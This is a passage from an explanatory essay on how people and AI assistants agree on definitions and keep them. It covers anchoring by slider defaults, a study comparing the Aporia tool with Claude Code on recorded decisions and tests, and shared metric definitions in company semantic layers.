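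Researchers could measure how much a slider's starting value influences the user's definition. They could give half the users a slider for "rare" that starts at 5 sightings and the other half one that starts at 20. If both groups finish near the same number, people probably had a standard in mind. If each group stays near its starting point, the starting value has largely determined the definition.

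An assistant can reduce its influence by asking for the user's view before showing her any results. The dietitians and teachers in the study by Szymanski and colleagues drew heavily on their professional knowledge before they saw the model's answers. One dietitian set limits for sugar, fibre and protein in breakfast cereals. What they added later was more often about layout and readability. The assistant could therefore ask the owner of the log what the page is for, save her reply, and compare the finished list with it. She would still be free to change her mind, and the comparison would show both of them any change.

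### Keeping the agreed definition

A user and an assistant can easily lose a definition they agreed on in conversation, because later messages bury it and a new session may start without it. Aporia keeps each decision as a short entry in a list beside the code, where the programmer can edit it. If a programmer decides that authors must not see who reviewed their papers, Aporia also writes tests that fail if the program shows an author the reviewers' names.

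Kasibatla and colleagues asked 14 programmers to add two features to a website for managing conference papers. Each programmer used Aporia for one feature and Claude Code, a standard coding agent, for the other, with the same language model in both. Afterwards, the programmers described the rules in their software without looking at it. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One programmer believed that unrelated users could see nothing, when those users could open the paper.

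The list of decisions probably helped more than the tests. Ten programmers said the list helped them keep track of what they had decided, while eleven said they didn't always engage with the tests. The agent could still use the tests to check its work, but they were too long for people to read at a glance.

The note suggested earlier for the wildlife page could include a few readable tests:

```
Decision: "rare" means on fewer than 1% of county checklists
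Reason:   choosing records to send to the county recorder
Tests:    flag a species on 0.5% of checklists
          do not flag a species on exactly 1%
          never flag the robin
Review:   when new county checklists come out
```

These tests show whether the code follows the decision, but not whether 1% is the right number. Aporia's approach also leaves out any decision that a test can't check and any question that nobody thought to ask. A recorded decision may be impossible to carry out. One programmer decided to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, but the website had no data on either.

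Companies have the same problem on a larger scale because many people ask questions about the same data. Some store shared definitions of their metrics in a semantic layer between the database and its users. If a company defines an active customer once, as one who has placed an order in the past 90 days, every report and assistant can use that definition, and two managers who ask for the count on the same day should get the same answer.

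A manager who wants to win back lost customers may still need a much longer period if people buy the product only once a year. Shared definitions also don't help with words the company has never defined, such as "struggling". And if the company shortens the period from 90 to 60 days, the number of active customers will probably fall even if nobody changes their behaviour. A chart that covers the change needs to use one rule throughout or mark the date of the switch. An assistant should therefore state which stored definition it used, including the version, and let the manager use a different one for her own request without changing it for everyone else.
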